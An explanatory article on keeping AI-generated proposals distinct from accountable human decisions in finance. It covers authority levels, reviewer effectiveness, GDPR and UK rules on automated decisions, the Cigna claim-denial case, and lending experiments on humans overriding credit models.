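# Keeping AI proposals apart from human decisions in financial governance, and the skills needed to check AI outputs

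## What separates a proposal from a decision when money is at stake

Financial governance is the set of rules and habits that determine who may commit an organisation's money and who answers for it afterwards. It covers lending, insurance claims, payments, bookkeeping, fraud control and boards' financial decisions. In each area, a named individual, the accountable person, must answer for a decision to the board, a supervisor or a court.

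Finance has used algorithms for decades, notably in credit scoring and fraud detection. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) points out that after 2022, large language models became able to work directly with the documents, emails and tables that finance departments handle every day. Some newer systems are AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with tools, such as querying records or preparing payments.

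Much of what these systems produce is a proposal, which suggests a financial action or judgement and has no effect until someone or something with authority accepts it. A decision is the act that commits the organisation, under authority that traces back to an accountable person. Organisations drew this distinction for human staff long before they used AI, and most of the mechanisms they built for it are still in use.

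### One supplier payment

A packaging company sends a manufacturer an invoice for £18,400. An accounts payable clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, enters a payment, and passes it to the finance manager for release. The payment is a proposal until the manager releases it, and discarding it before then would waste only a few minutes. Releasing it moves the money into someone else's account.

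The oldest control on the step from proposal to decision is segregation of duties, the rule that no one may both start and approve the same transaction. When two people split these roles, the arrangement is often called maker-checker. A clerk who wants to commit fraud then needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes. Firms usually extend the rule to supplier records, so that anyone who can change a supplier's bank details cannot also pay that supplier.

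Delegated limits set how much each person may approve. The finance manager might release payments up to £25,000 and the finance director up to £250,000, with anything larger going to the board. The manager's approval binds the company only because the board delegated that authority in writing, either directly or through others. An audit trail records who entered the payment, who released it, when, and which documents they relied on, so that someone can reconstruct the event later.

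Larger organisations also divide control into three lines. The first is the business, where the clerk and the manager are responsible for the payment and its risks. The second is a risk-control function, which writes the payment rules, watches for breaches and challenges the business when the rules look too loose. The third is internal audit, which tests whether the other two do their jobs. It reports to the board so that the finance director cannot quietly set aside its findings.

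When an AI system takes over the clerk's work, it reads the invoice, finds the purchase order and drafts the payment, and the manager still releases it. The two roles remain, but they may be less separate than before. Instead of the bundle of documents the clerk used to hand over, the manager may now see a one-line summary, "matched to order, no exceptions", from the same system that drafted the payment. If that system misread the account number, the summary repeats the error. Verification means checking an AI output against evidence independent of the AI's own account. For the manager, this means opening the invoice or, if the supplier's bank details have changed, ringing the supplier on a number already on file.

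Default settings can remove the distinction between a proposal and a decision. Suppose the software sends every drafted payment at five o'clock unless the manager objects. The drafts look like proposals, but they take effect without anyone accepting them. Whoever chose that setting made the real decision for every future payment at once, without seeing any of them.

### Four levels of authority

In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) sorts AI systems in finance into four levels of authority: assisting, recommending, acting with approval, and acting autonomously. In lending, an agent at the first level retrieves an applicant's credit data. At the second it recommends loan terms, at the third it issues terms that a person has accepted, and at the fourth it approves, denies or prices the loan alone. In Han's trading example, the agent retrieves market data at the first level, proposes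 trades at the second, submits approved orders at the third, and executes and adapts without a person at the fourth. The underlying model may be identical at every level.

The supplier payment can be handled at the same four levels. An assisting system fetches the purchase order and leaves the rest to the clerk. A recommending system suggests paying £18,400 on the 30th, and a person then types the payment into the bank's portal. A system that needs approval fills in the payment, and the manager only has to confirm it. A system that acts alone makes the payment, and the manager reads about it in a report.

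Two of these steps matter more than the others. One is the move from recommendation to action with approval, which looks small because a person still says yes, makes it easier to rubber-stamp proposals, or routinely approve them without real examination. A person who has to type in an amount and an account number will look at them, if only to copy them, and a confirm button removes that accidental check.

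At the top level, nobody decides on individual payments. Someone decided earlier to let the system make payments of a certain kind, and that person remains accountable for all of them. This need not be reckless, since companies already pay rent by standing order. But while a manager releasing a single payment needs to know whether that payment is right, the person accountable for the whole class needs to know how often the system errs across thousands of payments and how large the errors can get.

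Han focuses on the evidence that remains after a decision. The more authority a system holds, the more evidence an institution needs to justify how the system used it. Han calls a shortfall in this evidence the Verifiability Gap. For a given decision, the gap is the verification required minus the verification available, or zero if there is enough. The verification available depends on explainability, which is a faithful link from the outcome back to the inputs and rules that produced it, and reproducibility, which is the ability to reconstruct the process under documented conditions.

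An ordinary audit trail may not be enough to explain or reproduce a decision. In Han's credit experiment, a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor who has only the refreshed model cannot reproduce the original denial, and the new model's explanation does not account for it. Many firms rent their models from outside providers, who can update them on their own schedule, so this can happen without the firm changing anything. Han argues that approval becomes "performative" when an auditor can neither follow nor reproduce what an agent did.

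Han notes that a full record would not make the decision a good one. In another of the paper's studies, on real credit applications, a system gave perfectly reproducible answers after losing the ability to tell one case from another. The practical advice is therefore to let the system's authority lapse whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially, until someone authorises it again. The manufacturer would have to authorise a new version of its invoice-reading model as it would a new clerk.

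### Which decisions to delegate

The four levels describe how much authority a system has. Sisodia offers a Decision Delegation Matrix for deciding how much it should have. One axis covers the consequence of an error and how easily the firm can reverse it, and the other covers the strength of independent verification.

| | Weak independent verification | Strong independent verification |
|---|---|---|
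| **Higher consequence, harder to reverse** | Human-owned: AI mainly retrieves and reworks information or supports scenarios; people keep the decision | Co-decision: AI may recommend or prepare an action; human sign-off, a record of sources and an audit trail are mandatory |
| **Lower consequence, easier to reverse** | Assist or experiment: people check the output before using it | Bounded execution: AI carries out selected actions automatically, within limits and with monitoring and a way to undo them |

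Assigning the packaging invoice to a cost category belongs in the bottom row. If the system books it under "office supplies", an accountant can move it next month without any loss of money. Paying the invoice to a bank account that the supplier has never used before belongs in the top row, because a fraudster may empty that account within the hour. The call to the known number moves this payment from the left column to the right. Probably the most useful point in the matrix is that a firm that wants to delegate more can invest in better checks instead of waiting for a better model.

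Sisodia's matrix is a proposal based on a review of existing research and company disclosures. Sisodia ran no experiments on it and states that it is not a regulatory standard. Its vertical axis combines consequence with reversibility, so some cases have no obvious row. An instant payment of £40 has low consequence but may be impossible to recall, while a large misstatement in the draft accounts has high consequence but is easy to correct before publication. The matrix also does not account for volume, and ten thousand wrong payments of £40 come to £400,000. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, raises a question the matrix leaves open, which is who can intervene. A bank that gives an agent bounded authority still needs a particular person with the access and standing to stop it.

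### How to score a review

Most of these arrangements rely on a reviewer, who examines a proposal before or after it takes effect. How much the reviewer helps can be calculated, and the result is less reassuring than one might expect.

Two numbers describe a reviewer's performance. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops. The false override rate is the share of right proposals that the reviewer rejects or changes. Suppose a reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2% checks 1,000 drafted payments from a system that gets 30 of them wrong, then 1,000 from a better system that gets 5 wrong. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

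| Of 1,000 proposals | 30 wrong | 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals caught | 18 | 3 |
| Wrong proposals missed | 12 | 2 |
| Right proposals overturned | about 19 | about 20 |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 48% | 13% |
| Cost ratio at which review breaks even | about 1.1 | about 6.6 |

The last row compares the cost to the firm of a missed error with the cost of a wrongful override. With 30 errors, the reviewer prevents 18 losses and causes about 19 needless delays, so review is worthwhile once a missed error costs slightly more than a wrongful override. With 5 errors, the reviewer prevents only 3 losses but causes about 20 needless delays, so a missed error must cost about 6.6 times as much as a wrongful override for review to be worthwhile.

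Suppose a share *p* of proposals is wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong proposals but also override a share *f* of the correct ones. Review breaks even when the cost of a missed error divided by the cost of a false override equals *f*(1 − *p*) / (*c* × *p*). This break-even ratio rises as *p* falls.

This leaves out the reviewer's time. Suppose a wrongful override costs £50 in phone calls and late fees, and reviewing a payment costs £2 in wages. Over 1,000 payments from the better system, the firm spends £2,000 on reviewing, loses about £995 to needless delays, and catches 3 errors. To break even, it must save about £1,000 per error caught. Review is clearly worthwhile for an £18,400 payment to a stranger's account but not for a stationery bill, and a firm that reviews both the same way wastes the reviewer's attention on the stationery.

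Firms need to measure a reviewer's catch rate and false override rate separately. The careful reviewer of the better system is right 97.8% of the time, while a colleague who approves everything unread is right 99.5% of the time. A firm that tracks only overall accuracy, or only how often reviewers agree with the AI, will therefore give the higher rating to the reviewer who checks nothing.

The calculation also assumes that the catch rate stays at 60% when errors become rare. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, is a good reason to doubt this. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes a warning from earlier work that AI may reduce critical engagement, particularly in routine or lower-stakes tasks. The paper does not measure this effect, but approving supplier payments is the kind of routine task the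 warning describes.

Because errors are rare, the reviewer's own experience strengthens the bias. A manager who releases 40 payments a day from the better system sees a wrong one about once a week. Most of the manager's objections are mistaken, about 20 in every 23, and each mistaken objection irritates a supplier and teaches the manager that the system was right. Objecting less then seems sensible. If the catch rate falls from 60% to 20% while the false override rate stays the same, the reviewer stops only one error per 1,000 payments and the break-even ratio rises to about 20.

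The firm still benefits from the better system, since 4 errors now get through instead of 12. But the human check contributes very little to that improvement, and a board reassured by it is relying on a safeguard that has mostly stopped working.

### How widely firms use AI in financial decisions

The newest official figures for the United Kingdom come from the Bank of England survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The central bank ran it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, and the two published it on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% use AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, which included questions about agents, 80% have deployed them.

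Most of the firms (80%) use agents to support decisions, 46% have agents that can execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% have agents that act but need human approval for certain actions. Firms could evidently report more than one arrangement. Only 2%, or about two firms, have agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. At most 9% use agents, or plan to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. On Han's scale, British financial firms mostly use agents at the lower levels and rarely at the top.

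The 2% figure is not comparable with the 2% in the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), so the two cannot show whether autonomous AI use has changed. The 2026 figure is the share of firms that have any broadly autonomous agent, whereas the 2024 figure is the share of AI use cases that were fully autonomous. Sisodia cites the 2024 figure alongside the finding that 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making.

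JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater also do not allow AI to decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. The same report cites the UK survey's finding that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, yet only 24% of firms say they understand such third-party systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances. A supplier's assurance is weak verification, however the approval screen is designed. Firms' internal controls also have gaps. DIGIT reports that 94% of the full respondents have firmwide AI policies or standards, but only around half carry out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

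For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026, along with AI vendors and regulators. Of the firms, 57% use AI for fraud detection, 54% for credit risk and underwriting, and 52% for checks on money laundering and customer identity. These shares include pilots. About half of the firms using AI for fraud detection have fully deployed it, as have slightly smaller shares in the other two areas. AI is used for payments monitoring by 47% of firms. Only 82 firms use it for claims management, and 23 of those have fully deployed it. Participation was voluntary, firms assessed themselves, and smaller institutions make up a relatively large part of the sample, so the percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

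Surveys that technology suppliers pay for tend to give higher figures. Finastra, which sells software to banks, found that 99% of UK financial firms use AI (Computer Weekly, *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'*), compared with 86% in the official survey. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products, surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries with the research firm FT Longitude. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 76% of them expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, while 18% have fully working governance for AI today and 42% lack a defined way to switch off a model that exceeds its limits. This gap between expectations and governance may well be real, but a seller of governance software also has a commercial interest in finding it.

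Differing definitions of autonomy explain some of the spread between the official 2% and higher figures. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, which found that 62% of financial firms have deployed agents and that 93% of those firms give them autonomy. If "autonomy" includes acting within preset rules, well over half of the firms with agents in the UK survey would also be in that group. For example, a firm whose agent pays approved suppliers up to £500 could truthfully say that the agent is autonomous or that it isn't.

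There is no agreement on who should answer for such an agent's mistakes. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that regulators most often place primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution (38%). Only 18% of the financial firms agree, and their most common answer (35%) was that responsibility should depend on the case.

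## When the law treats a credit score or a signed claim denial as a machine's decision

Establishing who is responsible for a refused loan first requires knowing whether a person refused it. In Europe, courts and regulators mostly settle that under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article doesn't apply if the lender can show that a human made the decision, so it matters a great deal what that human must do for the decision to count as theirs.

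### The score that decided a loan

The main European ruling on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. It came from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts. SCHUFA is a German credit agency. It groups people with similar characteristics and uses each group's past behavior to score how likely a person is to repay.

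A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She then went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

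The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is already an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The scoring company is then making the decision, even though it isn't the lender. SCHUFA had in effect argued that a score is only a proposal. This is formally right, since a score does nothing to anyone until a lender acts on it, but the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient.

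The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of an automated decision, because it had not made one. The lender might owe her an explanation but generally couldn't give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

This gap also makes the score hard to verify. A loan officer can check an applicant's stated income against payslips but must rely on the agency for the score. An officer who cannot explain the score to the applicant is also poorly placed to challenge it. The problem extends beyond German credit scores, since few British financial firms say they understand their suppliers' AI systems in depth.

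Credit scoring can still be lawful after the ruling, because Article 22 permits solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

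It is less clear how strongly a lender may rely on a score before the score becomes the decision. A commentary on Mondaq, a site for legal articles, raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice, and the judgment gives no percentage. The finding about refusals covers only low scores. An applicant with a high score may still be refused because of income, so the score works as a veto rather than a full decision.

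Agreement between a lender's decisions and a credit score is ambiguous evidence of whether anyone reviewed the files. When a system is rarely wrong, even a careful reviewer accepts nearly everything it proposes, so a bank that studies every file and a bank that studies none might both refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The CJEU looked at what usually happens after a low score, but a regulator has to look at what the reviewer does to tell the two banks apart.

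### What the applicant may ask to know

In February 2025 the court addressed explanations in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. A reviewer ought to catch such a contradiction, and a customer cannot contest it without knowing how the assessment worked.

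The CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation they can use. The firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The firm can't meet this requirement just by handing over a formula, though it may be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result.

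A firm can still object that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), the firm must then disclose the secret to a court or supervisory authority, which decides what the person may see. SCHUFA had refused to disclose its weights.

Under the words "actually applied", a general description of credit scoring is not enough. A lender has to reconstruct how its system treated a particular applicant on a particular day, possibly months later and after a model update. That evidence is missing in Han's credit experiment. A lender that can produce such an explanation for a court can also show it to the loan officer before the refusal goes out, so that the officer has more than a number to check.

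### EU enforcement and the AI Act

Rijo (2026) confirmed on 16 October, in *Explaining automated decision-making*, that Article 22 still restricts automated decisions. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword the article as a list of conditions under which firms may take such decisions, but this changes nothing for lenders until the EU's legislators adopt it.

Breaking the existing rule can be expensive. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a fine that the Dutch regulator imposed in 2026. (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators.) Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers whom they flagged for possible fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and persistently low ratings could end in permanent deactivation. The investigation began with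 complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, who said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has appealed. A bank that freezes accounts on a fraud alert does something quite similar to its customers.

The EU's AI Act will separately require human oversight of AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A lender that uses such a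 system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed amendments in 2026 that postponed them to 2 December 2027.

A lender could meet Article 14 with a trained supervisor who watches the system's results, understands its weaknesses and can switch it off, even if no one looks at individual loan applications. Every refusal would still be solely automated under Article 22. Lenders that treat "human oversight" as a single requirement are likely to overlook this difference.

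### The British rule since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. A credit score is profiling, so a lender's reliance on one is some reason to suspect that its decision was solely automated.

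Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. A British lender may refuse loans by machine if it tells applicants about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health data, and a firm may not rely on "recognised legitimate interest" as its legal ground for solely automated decisions. Ministers may also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

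The Act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, tried to do so in draft guidance in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, a human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
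- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement either, since that happens long before any particular person applies. The ICO also wants firms to record how the human took part.

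The draft emphasises that the review has to come before the firm applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this *involvement* from *intervention*, a review that an applicant requests after a solely automated decision. A lender with an excellent appeals team but no one checking refusals beforehand offers only intervention. In one ICO example, a bank's system sets customers' credit limits in real time and a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO treats that as lacking meaningful involvement.

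For now, lenders have a binding definition but only a non-binding draft of the guidance on what it means. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported in August that the regulator expected to finish the guidance that summer. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027.

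### How unevenly firms apply the idea

The ICO published a draft impact assessment with the guidance. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) finds that human oversight varies widely and that firms implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. It draws on a government study of businesses that use AI, in which 84% say they check the outputs, 67% say they check them significantly, and 2% report no oversight.

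Those numbers cover all kinds of AI use, including many that involve no decision about a person. The firms also described their own checking, and a manager who glances at a summary and clicks "confirm" could honestly answer that the firm checks its outputs. The survey is decent evidence that practice differs between firms, but it can't show how many of those checks would pass the ICO's tests.

In 2024, only 1% of British businesses that handle digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. The ICO suggests that the true figure is low because many systems keep a human involved, so firms describe them as decision support. The regulator's own work on recruitment gives reason to doubt those descriptions. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) reports that more than 30 employers volunteered to speak to the ICO about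 their hiring tools. According to Arnold & Porter, the ICO concluded that many employers with such tools were probably making solely automated decisions, and that several did not know or acknowledge it. If lenders are similar, machines are making a fair number of the decisions that lenders say they only support.

The assessment's figures for finance have a similar problem. It adopts the Bank of England's 2024 figure of 55%, which covers AI uses with any degree of automated decision-making. That is almost certainly too high under the ICO's own definition, which requires the absence of meaningful human involvement. The true share lies somewhere between the 2% of uses that were fully autonomous and 55%, depending on how many human reviewers are meaningfully involved in the decisions.

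### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in March 2023 on what may be the best-known case of nominal review. Over two months in 2022, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna's tool, PxDx, compared the code for a procedure with a list of diagnosis codes for which Cigna would pay. This was not AI in any interesting sense. If the codes did not match, the tool put the claim in a batch of proposed denials. A doctor then signed the batch, so on paper the doctor made the decision. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off 50 denials took about ten seconds.

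Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the technology checks whether doctors have submitted the right codes for common, low-cost procedures, and so helps them get paid faster. The company also said that the review happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care, and that providers can resubmit a claim or appeal.

The point about care is fair, but a denied claim can still leave the patient with the bill. The ICO would class an appeal as intervention, and it helps only people who appeal. Cigna estimated that about 5% of people would appeal denials for one type of test, according to an internal document ProPublica obtained.

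British data protection law does not govern an American insurer's dealings with American patients, but the ICO's tests still help show what went wrong at Cigna. The doctors were medically qualified, presumably had the authority to withhold a signature, and signed before the denial took effect, so the process could meet several of the tests on paper. The process failed because nobody could assess a claim, or take the patient's data into account, in 1.2 seconds.

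Under the ICO's draft guidance, a decision is not the machine's when software merely applies a rule that a human has already set. For example, a shop chooses which payment cards to accept, and the till carries out that choice. On this less obvious reading, the people who wrote Cigna's code list decided every denial in advance, like whoever chose the five o'clock default for supplier payments. The doctors' signatures then added little except the appearance that someone had made a medical judgement about each patient.

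In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argue that their insurance plans reserve decisions about medical necessity for a medical director and that Cigna left those decisions to an algorithm. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

### One van loan, refused twice

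To see how the British tests apply, suppose a self-employed electrician asks a lender for £9,000 over four years to buy a van. The scoring system gives her 541 points, below the cut-off of 560, and proposes refusal, mainly because she missed a credit card payment and her income is irregular.

At the first lender, a loan officer sees the applicant's name, the score and the word "decline" above a confirm button. The officer has about 300 such cases to clear that day. The officer has been trained on the software's menus but not on the model. Approving anyone below the cut-off requires a manager's signature, and no officer has asked for one this year. The officer confirms after four seconds, and the lender sends the refusal.

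At the second lender, the officer receives the same proposal, but the system holds the letter back. The officer opens the credit file and six months of bank statements. The missed payment was the card company's mistake, which it has since corrected. The officer also knows from training that the model marks down uneven income even when the average is adequate, so works out her average. After tax, rent and existing debts, the electrician has about £110 a month to spare, but the loan would cost her about £230. The officer, who may approve loans of up to £15,000 alone, refuses this one and writes down why, having spent twelve minutes on the case.

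| ICO test | Four-second review | Twelve-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Review at a point where it can affect the outcome | In form only: the officer acts before the letter goes but assesses nothing | Yes: the letter waits for the officer's assessment |
| Ability to influence the outcome | Barely: the screen offers one practical choice | Yes |
| Discretion and authority to alter it | No: a manager must sign | Yes, up to £15,000 |
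| Training in the system's logic and limits | No | Yes: the officer knows how the model treats uneven income |
| Use of the relevant data | No: only the score | Yes: credit file and bank statements |

Both lenders refuse the loan. The first lender's refusal is solely automated, which is not in itself unlawful in Britain. But a lender that sincerely believes its officer decided is unlikely to tell the electrician that a machine did, or to offer her the safeguards required for automated decisions. That failure would probably be the breach, and the lender might learn of it only when she complained. In the EU, the lender would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22 to make a solely automated decision.

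The second refusal falls outside Articles 22A to 22D because a person made it. The electrician also gets a true reason, which she can act on by clearing a debt or finding a cheaper van. The first lender would have told her that she had missed a payment when she had not.

### Whether the tests reward the right thing

The second lender's officer spent twelve minutes on the case and reached the answer the machine had proposed. A sceptic could say the law rewards the lender for a show of effort. The ICO's tests cover what reviewers know, may do and look at, but not whether their decisions turn out better than the model's, so an officer who reads every file and then follows a bad hunch passes. Whether loan officers improve on a model at all is an open empirical question, and some financial supervisors doubt that a human in the loop is much of a safeguard.

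Reviewer activity is also easy to fake. A lender that fears an inspection can make reviewers wait 90 seconds before they can click confirm, and add a box for comments. If Cigna had done the same, its 300,000 denials would have taken 7,500 hours instead of 100, but a doctor who answered email during the wait would have left much the same record as one who read the files.

The ICO's earlier advice had a related weakness. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO advised firms to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system "and cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. The second condition protects a careful reviewer of a good system, who will agree most of the time for good reason. But the easiest way to demonstrate independence is to disagree now and then, and an officer who overturns a few sound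 proposals to appear independent makes the lending worse.

I̶n̶ defence of the tests, they were never meant to measure the quality of lending.

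## Loan officers and bank advisers who can overrule a model

Lenders record who repaid, so researchers can measure the financial effect of overriding a model more easily in lending than in most other work. Some studies compare people with a model when each decides alone. In others, people see the model's proposal and may change it, and researchers compare their decisions with the proposal or with the decisions of people who had less freedom to change it. Much of the apparent conflict between the results comes from mixing up these comparisons.

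### A slider beside the credit score

Trade creditors are companies that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 of them and close to 500,000 of their customers. The creditors all subscribed to Credit2B, a platform on which a neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late. The platform turns that prediction into a credit score and a recommended credit line, and subscribers rely heavily on both.

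The researchers and the platform gave a random half of the lenders a slider that started at the model's recommended credit line, and told them to move the line "upward or downward to incorporate your expertise and private information". The other half saw only the score and the recommendation. Lenders in both groups could extend more or less credit than the model advised, but after the slider was introduced, the slider group's departures from the advice grew by 18% more than the other group's.

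The slider led lenders to shift credit between customers without extending more overall, and the typical increase was much larger than the typical cut. Their portfolios then improved more than the other group's, both in how promptly customers paid and in customers' later credit scores.

The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public financial statements nor a social media account. The two groups did equally well for listed companies and for private firms with a social media account. A supplier who has dealt with a small workshop for ten years may know things about it that aren't in any database, but suppliers apparently knew little that the model had missed about companies with information online.

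Discretion to overrule the model raised credit risk where suppliers offering credit were competing for the same customer. Those suppliers also won more future orders, so they may have knowingly accepted riskier customers. The model's only target was late payment, but the suppliers also wanted sales. A firm that scored its staff only on late payments would count some of these overrides as mistakes.

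Costello and colleagues warn that their experiment was short and that trade credit may not resemble other lending. The paper discloses that Costello sits on the platform's advisory board. Every lender in the experiment had the machine's score, so it did not compare unaided people with a machine.

### Two million car loan applications

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compares automated and human underwriting at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. The lender launched an automated underwriting system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, either to the system, which decided without human involvement, or to its human underwriters. About 2 million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans.

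In relative terms, the machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable than loans underwritten by people and 6.8% less likely to default. Profitability rose by 2.7 percentage points from 26.4%, and the default rate fell by 1.6 points, which implies that nearly a quarter of the loans underwritten by people defaulted. The machine's loans also carried interest rates about 0.44 points higher, so borrowers paid for some of the extra profit.

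Many of the loans were still running, so Jansen and colleagues estimated their future payments from the record of older loans. The result does not depend on these estimates. Among the roughly 82,000 loans that had already ended, the machine's advantage was 2.8 points.

The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human underwriters and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the machine did better on riskier and more complex ones. Its lead grew with complexity, which the researchers measured by the expected size of the error in predicting default. They had considered that underwriters might do better on difficult files, because a person can weigh details that a formula ignores.

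Incentives explain another part of the gap. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate when a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. For a car worth $10,000, this rule applied to a loan of $12,600 but not to one of $12,400. The lender also had to outbid rivals for each loan, so an underwriter who wanted to win the deal had a reason to offer a risky borrower a loan just below the limit at an attractive rate.

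The data fit this explanation. Human underwriters were more likely to fund loans just below 125%, and in that range they charged less and accepted borrowers with lower credit scores, heavier debts and more bankruptcies. After three years, the default rate in this narrow band was 8 points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters' loans. The machine's profit advantage in the band was 7.5 points, almost three times its overall advantage.

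### How both results can hold

The car underwriters decided without a model's recommendation, so that experiment measures what a lender loses by using people instead of a model. The trade creditors started from a recommendation, so the slider experiment measures what a lender that already uses a model gains by letting people adjust the model's recommendations.

Someone who is less accurate than a model overall can still improve on it. A model might get 90 of 100 loans right, and an underwriter working alone might get 85. If the underwriter knows enough to correct three of the model's ten mistakes and changes nothing else, the pair gets 93 right. If the underwriter also overturns four sound proposals, the pair gets 89 right, which is worse than the model by itself. Whether the underwriter helps depends on their catch rate and false override rate, which can't be inferred from their accuracy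 when working alone.

The two experiments also involved different kinds of difficulty. A firm with no public accounts is hard to judge because the data do not exist. People have an advantage over models there, since a supplier who knows the owner can fill the gap. A complex car loan is hard to judge because a dozen conflicting facts have to be weighed. Models have the advantage in that case, because an underwriter working through a queue of dealers' applications probably has no extra facts to add.

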